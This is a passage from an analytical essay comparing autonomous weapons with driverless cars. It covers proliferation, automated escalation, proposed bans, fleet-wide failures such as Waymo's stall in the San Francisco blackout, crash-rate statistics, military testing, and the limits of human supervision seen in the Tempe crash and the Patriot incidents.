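Russell thinks both sides of the debate have paid too much attention to accuracy. Defenders of the weapons usually assume that armies will use them much as they now use piloted drones, only more precisely. *Robots in war* (2016), an article from the World Economic Forum, compares this to assuming that generals would fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears. The earlier calculation of harm per use illustrates the same point. The article also finds an inconsistency in the case for ethical robots, which holds that robots should replace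 the trained soldiers of law-abiding states because those soldiers break the rules so often, yet relies on dictators and terrorists to keep their own robots programmed to act humanely.

### Cheap copies and armed groups

The fear that autonomous weapons will spread like Kalashnikovs comes from how little it costs to copy software. An army may spend years teaching a program to recognise a truck from the air, but anyone who steals the program can load it onto as many drones as he can afford. Drones are also easy to buy. Walsh, in his reply to a critic in The Conversation, described swarms of armed quadcopters as technology "practically on the shelves of hardware stores".

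Russell cites the use of the Kargu-2 in Libya. This Turkish-made drone is the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive. According to a 2021 UN report, Kargus "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020, although the UN had banned all arms sales to the country. The episode shows that such drones can reach a civil war despite an embargo. It is weaker evidence about autonomy, because "remotely engaged" could also describe an attack by a pilot. Russell thinks the drones hunted on their own, but the report's wording doesn't establish whether a person chose the targets.

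Ganascia and colleagues argue that the letter contradicts itself. If only major powers can afford to develop the weapons, they say, the weapons will probably not become cheap enough for warlords, just as the nuclear arms race left most countries without a bomb. But software can be expensive to develop and still cheap to copy, whereas every nuclear bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium. Ganascia and colleagues partly concede this when they say that military powers could pioneer weapons that others then replicate.

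They were more persuasive in 2018 about feasibility. They expected the difficulty of describing a battlefield mathematically to delay the weapons the letter warned of, "perhaps indefinitely". By 2026 that forecast looks doubtful. In a joint statement with Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International cited growing reports that armed forces are already testing and deploying autonomous weapons. Both organisations campaign for a treaty, and their statement gives no count of the weapons or their owners. So there is good reason to expect the technology to spread, but neither this statement nor the Libyan case establishes that the black market that the signatories predicted will follow.

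### Machines that react to each other

Suppose two hostile navies patrol the same strait with armed drone boats. A boat from the first navy swerves to avoid a fishing net. A boat from the second classifies the swerve as the start of an attack and fires, and the first navy's other boats return fire within a second. By the time an officer on either side looks at her screen, several boats are burning and each navy has a recording of the other firing. The software on both sides worked as its programmers intended.

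Neither navy could have found the problem by testing its own boats, because the other navy keeps its software secret. Rival driverless car companies don't share their code either, but their cars meet every day on public roads, where engineers can study what happens and correct any problems.

Russell lists automated retaliation after a false alarm among the practical objections to autonomous weapons, and he reports that military planners take it seriously. He also fears a slower kind of escalation, because an army can always add more small weapons. A conflict could grow from ten deaths to a thousand and then to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold like the first use of a nuclear weapon.

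Two past events provide evidence for parts of this mechanism. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. If the response had been automatic, nobody would have made that judgment. On 6 May 2010 trading programs selling to one another helped to push American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. The main futures contract began to recover after its exchange paused trading for five seconds. The exchange could pause every trader at once, but nobody has that power over two navies.

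These episodes show that sensors raise false alarms and that automated systems can interact to produce results nobody wanted. The claim that two armies' weapons would start a war this way is conjecture. Their governments might still stop after the first exchange of fire, as governments often have after clashes between human crews. Programmers could also program the boats to retreat when a situation is unclear, though a navy whose boats always retreated would soon lose control of the strait.

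### Wars that cost less to start

A government has to face the families of soldiers who die in its wars, so it might go to war more readily if it could send machines instead. Dombrovszki, summarising this objection, gives three reasons why an army with autonomous weapons might fight more wars, many of them unjust: wars would cost less, fewer of its own people would die, and it would be more likely to win.

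Weapons that already keep soldiers out of danger offer some evidence. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it didn't need approval to continue bombing Libya, partly because there were no American troops on the ground and little risk of American casualties. The lower risk made the campaign easier to defend at home. But many of the aircraft over Libya had pilots in them, so war had become much easier politically before anyone removed the human operator. How much easier autonomy would make it is a guess. A president who can already order a strike by remote control gains little political benefit from removing the remote pilot too, unless a shortage of pilots was limiting the number of strikes.

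Dombrovszki takes his reply from Strawser, who used it to defend remotely piloted drones. Strawser wrote that the objection applies to "any asymmetry in military-technological development whatsoever". Cannon, steamships and nuclear weapons all gave their first owners an advantage that could have tempted them into unjust wars. Dombrovszki concludes that anyone who rejects autonomous weapons for this reason should also oppose every other new military technology except medicine, even if it is defensive.

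This shows that the temptation is not unique to autonomous weapons, but it doesn't mean that people must treat every military advance alike. Better body armour makes war slightly safer for the side that wears it, while a robot army might nearly eliminate its owner's casualties. Governments also made special treaties to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, one of Dombrovszki's own examples.

The reply also doesn't address Russell's main worry. People who fear easier wars assume that only one side has the weapons, while those who fear new Kalashnikovs assume that everybody has them. Both fears could come true in turn, if a few powerful armies first use the weapons to fight wars more easily and their enemies then copy them. Russell used the second stage to appeal to the powerful states' self-interest. He compared autonomous weapons with biological ones, which Richard Nixon renounced in 1969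 after becoming convinced that cheap weapons of mass killing would make the United States less secure.

### Whether a ban would stop the wrong people

Galliott (2015), in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, calls UN bans "virtually useless" because "bad guys" ignore them, and points to people who have lost a leg to a recently laid mine. If he is right, a ban would disarm only the careful armies. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* reports that the journalist Evan Ackerman also doubts that anybody can keep armed robots from appearing. The philosopher Patrick Lin, in comments to Gizmodo reproduced by Stanford CIS, sympathises with a ban but finds it hard to imagine how one could work, because armies could co-opt any AI research, including research on driverless cars.

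Walsh answers that a ban can work without being perfect. Some states still lay mines, but others have destroyed more than 40 million of them since the 1997 treaty. No arms company sells a laser designed to blind soldiers, even though hospitals use lasers on eyes. He thinks bans work largely through stigma, which keeps companies from building and advertising the weapon.

That answer is good where the danger comes from arms companies, but less convincing for a small group that can buy quadcopters and download software. Walsh's remark about hardware stores implies that a ban is harder to enforce as well as more urgent. Still, a militia that builds a dozen clumsy drones is less dangerous than one that buys ten thousand reliable ones, so a ban that stopped only factories would prevent much of the harm that worries Russell.

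Trager, in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, suggests a narrower option, nonproliferation, which means keeping the technology from spreading without asking the major powers to give it up. Russell and others have discussed another, a minimum size for autonomous weapons, modelled on an 1868 declaration that banned exploding ammunition below 400 grams. This would rule out swarms of tiny drones but allow autonomous tanks and submarines. Russell considers it better than nothing, but fears that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pressing against the limit.

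### When every car in a fleet has the same problem

Driverless cars multiply too, and all the cars in a fleet may run the same software. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. At a dark signal, Waymo's cars stop and take turns with other traffic, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many of them asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and they waited in the road for an answer.

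SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The number of cars must be lower, since Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800, so the figure probably counts stops. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of city records that Fast Company reviewed, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer.

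SFCTA reports that the stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's emergency line, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Delays like these could kill people in an earthquake.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. Each car's caution was sensible on its own, but trouble arose because hundreds of cautious cars shared a small group of remote operators. KQED reports that Waymo employed 70 of these operators for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Some robotaxis also blocked others, as Stanford CIS noted, and freeing one could mean moving another first. Driverless cars that behave acceptably alone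 can therefore cause trouble together, which is what worries critics of autonomous weapons.

Many robotaxis can also stop at once without a power cut. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan at about the same time. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes. According to the Slovak report *Autonómne vozidlá zlyhali* (2026), police blamed a system failure and nobody was hurt.

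A shared fault is more dangerous when the cars keep moving. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. Engineers assessing a fleet's safety therefore can't treat its cars as thousands of independent drivers. A robotaxi that misses a barrier may have a fault that all the others share, unlike a person who misses it because they are tired.

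The harm still differs from what Russell fears. Two cautious cars that confuse each other both stop and cause a traffic jam, whereas two weapons that must return fire both shoot. The remedy differs too. Waymo suspended its service when San Francisco's mayor demanded it. The company told the cars to pull over, brought them back to their depots in waves, and later sent the whole fleet an update to help it handle power cuts. The cars' shared software, which had spread the problem, also let Waymo distribute the correction. An army can update the weapons still in its stores, but it can't bring back the ones that have exploded, and the people under attack have no one they can contact to halt the rest.

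Driverless cars would come closest to Russell's container if an attacker sent the whole fleet a malicious update that turned the cars on pedestrians. Dombrovszki expects the planned links between cars and "smart cities" to create new weaknesses of this sort. A company can limit the damage by sending each update to a few cars first and watching them before updating the rest. An army could test its drones the same way, but launching them a few at a time would lose the military advantage of a swarm.

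## Whether it can be shown that the machine does less harm

A company that sends an update to a few cars first still has to judge from their driving whether the update is safe. Comparing a whole fleet with human drivers is the same problem on a larger scale. An army that claims its weapon spares more civilians than its gunners do also faces this problem. Both the company and the army need to know how often the machine does harm and how often people do harm in the same job. Past results are a guide to the future only if new situations resemble the old ones. Researchers now have good measurements of one company's fleet of cars, but armies have published almost nothing comparable for autonomous weapons.

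### Two ways to count crashes

Waymo publishes its crash record online, with an estimate of how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance. The edition that Waymo (2026) announced in September covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove with nobody at the wheel, up to the end of June. The cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than average drivers would have had (about 180 rather than about 1,020), and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death (3 rather than about 58). The figures include crashes that other drivers caused and injuries to people outside the Waymo car.

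The figure for human drivers is harder to establish because people who scrape bumpers at the kerb often drive off without telling the police. The operator of a self-driving car had to report even a scrape like that to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, until the agency raised the reporting threshold in June 2025. Comparing the raw numbers would therefore make human drivers look much safer than they are.

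Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to include crashes that were not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. After this correction, Waymo estimates that average drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. The rate for its own cars is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rate of serious-injury crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers.

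Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did the reverse in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), and removed the trivial robot crashes. They started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, involved a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. For the remaining 736, they judged from the descriptions whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the vehicle had been an ordinary car. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

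Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The researchers acknowledge that their judgments were subjective, but they included doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's rate. Federal records also list police involvement for 68% of the crashes the researchers had marked "yes" and 16% of those they had marked "no".

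Both methods could be wrong, but they would have to be wrong in different ways to produce the same false result. Their figures for individual cities agree less closely.

| City | Teoh and colleagues: crashes worth reporting to the police, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
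| Austin | 3% more | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | Not covered | 87% fewer |
| All | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

Austin is easier to explain, because Waymo's cars had driven only 555,000 miles there without a driver by the end of 2024 and had two crashes. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one-eighth to almost four times the human rate. Waymo's later figure for Austin is based on 21 million miles.

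The two studies also disagree about how often human drivers crash in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that average drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice is closer to the conditions its cars face, but it depends on more modelling. In Teoh and colleagues' figures, the injury crash rate in San Francisco was still 76% lower for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. The cars did better than people in both studies, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

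Another reason for caution is that Waymo knows exactly where and when its own cars drove but has no such record for people, as Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano told Turnbull (2026) in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*. Researchers must instead rely on official estimates of human mileage, which can be rough. The estimate for Phoenix fell by 18% between 2023 and 2024, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in reporting.

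### Which drivers and which roads

The human average includes people who were drunk, texting or racing. Teoh and colleagues point out that it therefore reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could. So neither study compares the cars with the "careful and competent" driver of British law.

Nobody can yet calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. But to match Waymo's record on serious injuries, their rate would have to be about a twentieth of the average. About three in ten American road deaths happen in crashes that involve a drunk driver, so removing drunk drivers from the average would not lower it nearly that far.

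Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of people's cars explains little of the difference.

Empty cars lower the number of injuries without any improvement in the driving, because they have no passengers to hurt. About half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. But airbags also deploy in empty cars, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

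Differences in the roads matter more. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Both studies exclude freeways, where speeds are highest. Neither provides much evidence about driving in snow, since Waymo's main cities get hardly any.

The results also apply to only one company. American operators have no national duty to publish their mileage, which researchers need to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes worth reporting that involved driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors company, but could not calculate a rate. Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later found that the company had not fully reported that crash, so even a legal duty to report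 doesn't guarantee complete data.

California collects some mileage data. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to a California State Assembly paper. Tesla's cars had driven only 380,000 miles unsupervised when the IIHS study came out, according to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site. Waymo estimates that average human drivers cause a serious injury about once every 5 million miles, so even if Tesla's cars had caused none over that distance, it would be very little evidence that they do less harm.

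### Dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone

Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in May 2026, a month before it recalled cars for entering construction zones. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026) reports more than a dozen incidents. Freeway trips resumed that summer, but three cars entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

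Waymo then halted freeway service across the country and issued two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, where the company said nobody had crashed or been hurt. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports.

Federal investigators are also looking at whether Waymo's cars stop for school buses. American drivers must stop when a bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company updated its whole fleet in November 2025 to prevent this. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running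 school bus stop signs*. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also examining a crash in January 2026 in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

Most of these incidents do not appear in the crash statistics. A car can pass a hundred stopped buses without hitting anybody and then kill a child at the next one. People pass stopped buses too, so a fair comparison would require knowing how often they do it per mile. But a low crash rate does not show that a car can cope with every situation, particularly one its makers rarely tested, such as a freeway lane that was open yesterday and has workers in it today.

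The bus inquiry is also relevant to RAND's argument for selling cars early, because RAND assumed that the cars would keep improving. They probably do improve overall, but a company can wrongly believe that it has fixed a fault and tell the regulator so.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Most people care most about deaths, but deaths are so rare per mile that their rate is hard to measure even with a very large fleet. If a car causes deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it will drive *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). Statisticians usually reject a rate that would make the observed record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3. So after *n* miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

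*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

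Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove a car safe before it went on sale, so no ordinary test fleet can provide statistical proof of fewer deaths before licensing. Waymo gathered most of its evidence while carrying the public. The German commission's standard was more practical than requiring proof, since regulators only had to expect less harm, which they can judge from less serious crashes and simulations. In one simulation, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are promising, but they depend on how realistic the company's simulator is.

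Waymo has not passed Kalra and Paddock's test, which allows no deaths, although its 271 million miles are almost exactly the distance they calculated. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026. In two of them, human drivers ran into empty Waymo cars from behind. In the third, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw him against the side of an empty Waymo car.

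The third is probably a death in Dallas that August. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, police said an SUV knocked the man into the next lane, where the Waymo car hit him. But Waymo said he struck the car's left rear after it had slowed to about 5 miles per hour.

No investigator has blamed Waymo for any of the three. A researcher who left them out for that reason would also have to leave out every death that a human driver did not cause, and the figure of 1.09 includes those deaths. A car that often braked without warning could also cause many crashes without ever being legally at fault. In a minor crash in Denver, two drivers complained that a Waymo car had stopped suddenly for no reason. The company said that it was yielding to a pedestrian, and police fined the driver who had followed too closely. Sudden braking does not seem to be a common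 problem with Waymo's cars, since Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often than they hit cars with human drivers, though the difference could be due to chance.

The better solution is to count every involvement in a fatal crash, for human drivers and driverless cars alike. In the cities Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles away from freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than 1.09 partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive before we could be 95% confident that its rate is lower than each of these.

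| Fatal events so far | To beat 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | To beat 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million miles | 136 million miles |
| 1 | 435 million miles | 215 million miles |
| 2 | 578 million miles | 286 million miles |
| 3 | 711 million miles | 352 million miles |

The Dallas death is not counted here because it came after June and in a city outside Waymo's total. That leaves two fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were in fatal crashes as often as human drivers are, they would have been in about six. A fleet no safer than people would have two or fewer by luck about 6% of the time, so the record suggests fewer deaths but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The estimate is rough, because the human figure comes from earlier years and a different mix of roads. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough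 to test deaths separately.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although the total combines six years of changing software. Most of the miles are recent, which reduces the problem, but a new version starts with no miles of its own. If it has a rare and deadly fault, the miles driven by older versions will make the fault hard to see in the total for a while.

### What an army would have to count

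A weapon that spares civilians could in theory be easier to test than a car, because wrongful deaths are much more common in air strikes than on the road. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 strikes by the American-led coalition in parts of northern Iraq, and reported in 2017 that about one in five had killed a civilian. If that is the human rate, about 15 strikes without a civilian death would be enough, by the rule of 3/*n*, to show that an autonomous weapon does better.

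But the coalition's figures implied one such strike in 157. To show a lower rate, the weapon would need about 470 clean strikes. The two estimates differ by a factor of 31, so a weapon could be far better than the aircrews by one estimate and far worse by the other. A fair test would also have to compare similar strikes, since bombing a city differs from bombing a desert road.

The army would then have to record how often it used the weapon, as an odometer records how far a car has driven. For a loitering munition, the count should include flights on which it searched but attacked nothing, since holding fire is one of the benefits its supporters promise.

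Somebody outside the army also has to check the results. After a crash in Phoenix, the police, the hospital and two insurers may each keep a record, and the company must report to NHTSA. After a strike, the army may have the only video, while the witnesses live in territory its enemy controls. Even an honest army can overestimate its success. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army first claimed that Patriot air-defence missiles had succeeded against about 80% of the Iraqi missiles they engaged over Saudi Arabia and 50% over Israel. In 1992, Congress's auditors found the strongest kind of evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of the engagements. The army had not collected the data needed to tell whether the others had succeeded or failed.

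### An enemy who studies the machine

Even if an army had complete records, it would learn less from them than Waymo learns from its own, because the rule of 3/*n* works only if future uses resemble past ones. Pedestrians in Phoenix will behave next year much as they did this year, but an enemy looks for the situations in which the weapon fails.

Suppose a munition's software misidentifies one vehicle in 100, always by mistaking a farm truck carrying pipes for a rocket launcher. An enemy who discovers this can load pipes onto every truck in the district, so that the army wastes munitions and kills farmers. The error rate might then rise to 50%, even though the software hasn't changed. The predictability of the setting therefore matters separately from measured performance, because a good record is weak evidence about the next attack when an opponent can change the setting.

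Devitt gives a subtler example of a record that could mislead. A soldier in a tank is about to fire at a building when her data feed shows civilians in front of it, so she holds fire. The feed has always been reliable, but this time the enemy has replaced it with false pictures. By coincidence, there are civilians in front of the building. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, a justified belief that is true only by luck. A log of results would record a correct decision, although the false feed would have shown civilians even if the street had been empty.

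She also describes a drone that normally confirms a target with its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. She suggests that if jamming cuts off the last two, the camera alone may not justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. An accuracy figure from tests with all three would be weak evidence of how accurate the camera is by itself. Jamming is also one of the main reasons an army would want the drone to be autonomous, so those tests would leave out the conditions in which the army most needs to know the drone's accuracy.

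### What Ukraine's drones can show

The most widely quoted public numbers on AI-guided weapons come from the war in Ukraine. A pilot flies a small drone towards a vehicle by radio, and jamming often breaks the link just before the drone arrives. With machine vision, the pilot marks the vehicle on a screen, and the drone follows it and strikes without further instructions. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

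If this is right, it is a large military gain, but it is not evidence that the machine chooses targets well. The pilot selected the vehicle, so the Pentagon would call the drone semi-autonomous. The figure measures how often drones reach the chosen target, not how often the target was lawful, so hitting an ambulance would count as a success if the pilot had chosen it. The figure also lacks the controls used in the comparisons for cars, because outsiders have no public list of flights to check whether the guided drones and the others attacked similar targets under similar jamming.

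Better aim could still protect civilians, because a drone that loses its signal may crash into a house. To find out, someone would have to record where drones that miss their targets land. Any result might soon be out of date, since Russian troops have responded to drones with new jamming, nets and decoys.

Formal tests are no more informative to the public. The Pentagon's directive requires autonomous weapons to work against adversaries who adapt, but armed forces seldom release detailed results. In 2023, the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled jet in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Officials later said the flights had met safety standards but declined to say which aircraft had won.

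### Secrets and things nobody can measure

Much of the missing evidence on weapons probably exists. An army knows how many munitions it has launched, and it may have test scores and video of the final seconds before impact. It has some good reasons to keep these secret, since an enemy who knew the software's mistakes could exploit them. But it could show them to cleared inspectors or a parliamentary committee, or publish the number of launches and civilian deaths without explaining how the software works. If a government refuses to do even that, the public has no grounds for accepting its claim that a weapon reduces harm.

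Even if every file were open, other gaps would remain. Nobody can observe what a human gun crew would have done in the same situation. Car researchers have this problem too, but they can average over billions of miles driven by people in the same cities. Battles differ too much for an average to be as informative. Investigators may also be unable to establish whether the dead were fighters or civilians, especially if the fighters wore no uniforms. Tests also cannot include tricks that the enemy has not yet invented.

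People may also disagree about what counts as a mistake by an autonomous weapon, whereas a broken leg in a car crash counts as harm no matter who does the scoring. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier whose sniper team in Afghanistan saw a little girl herding goats around their position while reporting it to the Taliban by radio. The team did not shoot her, but a machine following the law of war might have treated her as a lawful target. Anyone scoring the machine would have to decide whether shooting her was an error, and more data would not settle that question. Proportionality is even harder to score, because a tester has no correct answer to compare with the machine's.

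These difficulties are smallest for weapons with a narrow job. A navy can fire hundreds of target missiles at a shipboard gun over empty sea and record how many the gun stops. The navy can also fly airliner-like targets past the gun to see whether it holds fire. An enemy can still invent a faster missile, but an attack is harder to disguise because the missile has to fly at the ship. An army could test a drone that hunts armed men in a town just as many times and learn much less, because the men can put down their rifles, change their clothes or walk among their neighbours.

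## Whether a person in charge prevents mistakes

An army that cannot test a weapon against every trick an enemy might try can promise to keep a person in charge of it. Carmakers make the same promise for cars that cannot yet drive alone. Having a person in charge helps only if that person notices the machine's mistakes and corrects them without adding too many of their own. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who watch over machines and have mostly found that people do it badly, though some arrangements work much better than others.

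### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A doctor may prescribe the wrong dose because her software suggested it, which researchers call an error of commission. She may also miss a dangerous combination of drugs because the software gave no warning, which they call an error of omission.

People can also trust a machine too little, which is called "algorithm aversion". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the USS Vincennes as an example. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

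Attention also fades. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why airborne radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and press a key whenever it made a double step. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of them.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Suppose a machine fails once in 100 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures. Over 10,000 hours, it fails 100 times and she misses 10 of the failures. Engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable, but she grows bored and catches only half of its failures, so she misses 5 in the same number of hours.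 The improvement was still worth making, but it only halved the number of missed failures. If she had stayed as attentive as before, it would have cut them by 90%.

Even a person who notices an alert needs time to act on it. Zhang and colleagues (2019) collected 129 studies, many of them in simulators, of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car, and found an average of a little under three seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and less time if the situation was urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at 70 miles per hour with no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car at that speed travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

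Drivers can also take the wheel before they are ready to drive well. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Carmakers therefore have to plan for the slowest drivers, not the average one. All these times start from a clear request to take over, which a car that has misread the road may never make.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

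The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 alerted its operator a fifth of a second before impact. The NTSB reconstructed what the software and the operator were doing until then.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", then settles on "bicycle" | Looking down |
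| 1.5 | Labels her "other" again and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

Each time the software relabelled the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers also had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began, so she had to spot the danger herself.

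The operator was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. That would probably have been just enough time, given the takeover times in simulators. She had taken control within three seconds when the car sounded an alert 19 minutes earlier.

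The NTSB named the Uber operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber for making such a failure likely. She had driven the route 73 times with the automation on, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had installed cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

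A simple automatic braking system would probably have been a better safeguard than the person. Volvo, which built the car, simulated what its emergency braking would have done if Uber had left it on. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal. When Uber resumed testing, it left Volvo's braking on and put a second person back in the car.

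### Two Patriot crews in 2003

Operators can fail to prevent mistakes even when they are paying attention. The soldiers who operated Patriot air-defence missiles during the invasion of Iraq were watching their screens, but mistakes still happened.

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the soldiers believed it was coming for them. The jet's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the soldiers had less information about the surrounding airspace than they should have. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

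The soldiers had a minute, much longer than a driver gets, but they could not see the aircraft, and almost everything they knew about it came from the system that had misidentified it. Even if they had spent the whole minute checking their screen, they could still have reached the wrong answer.

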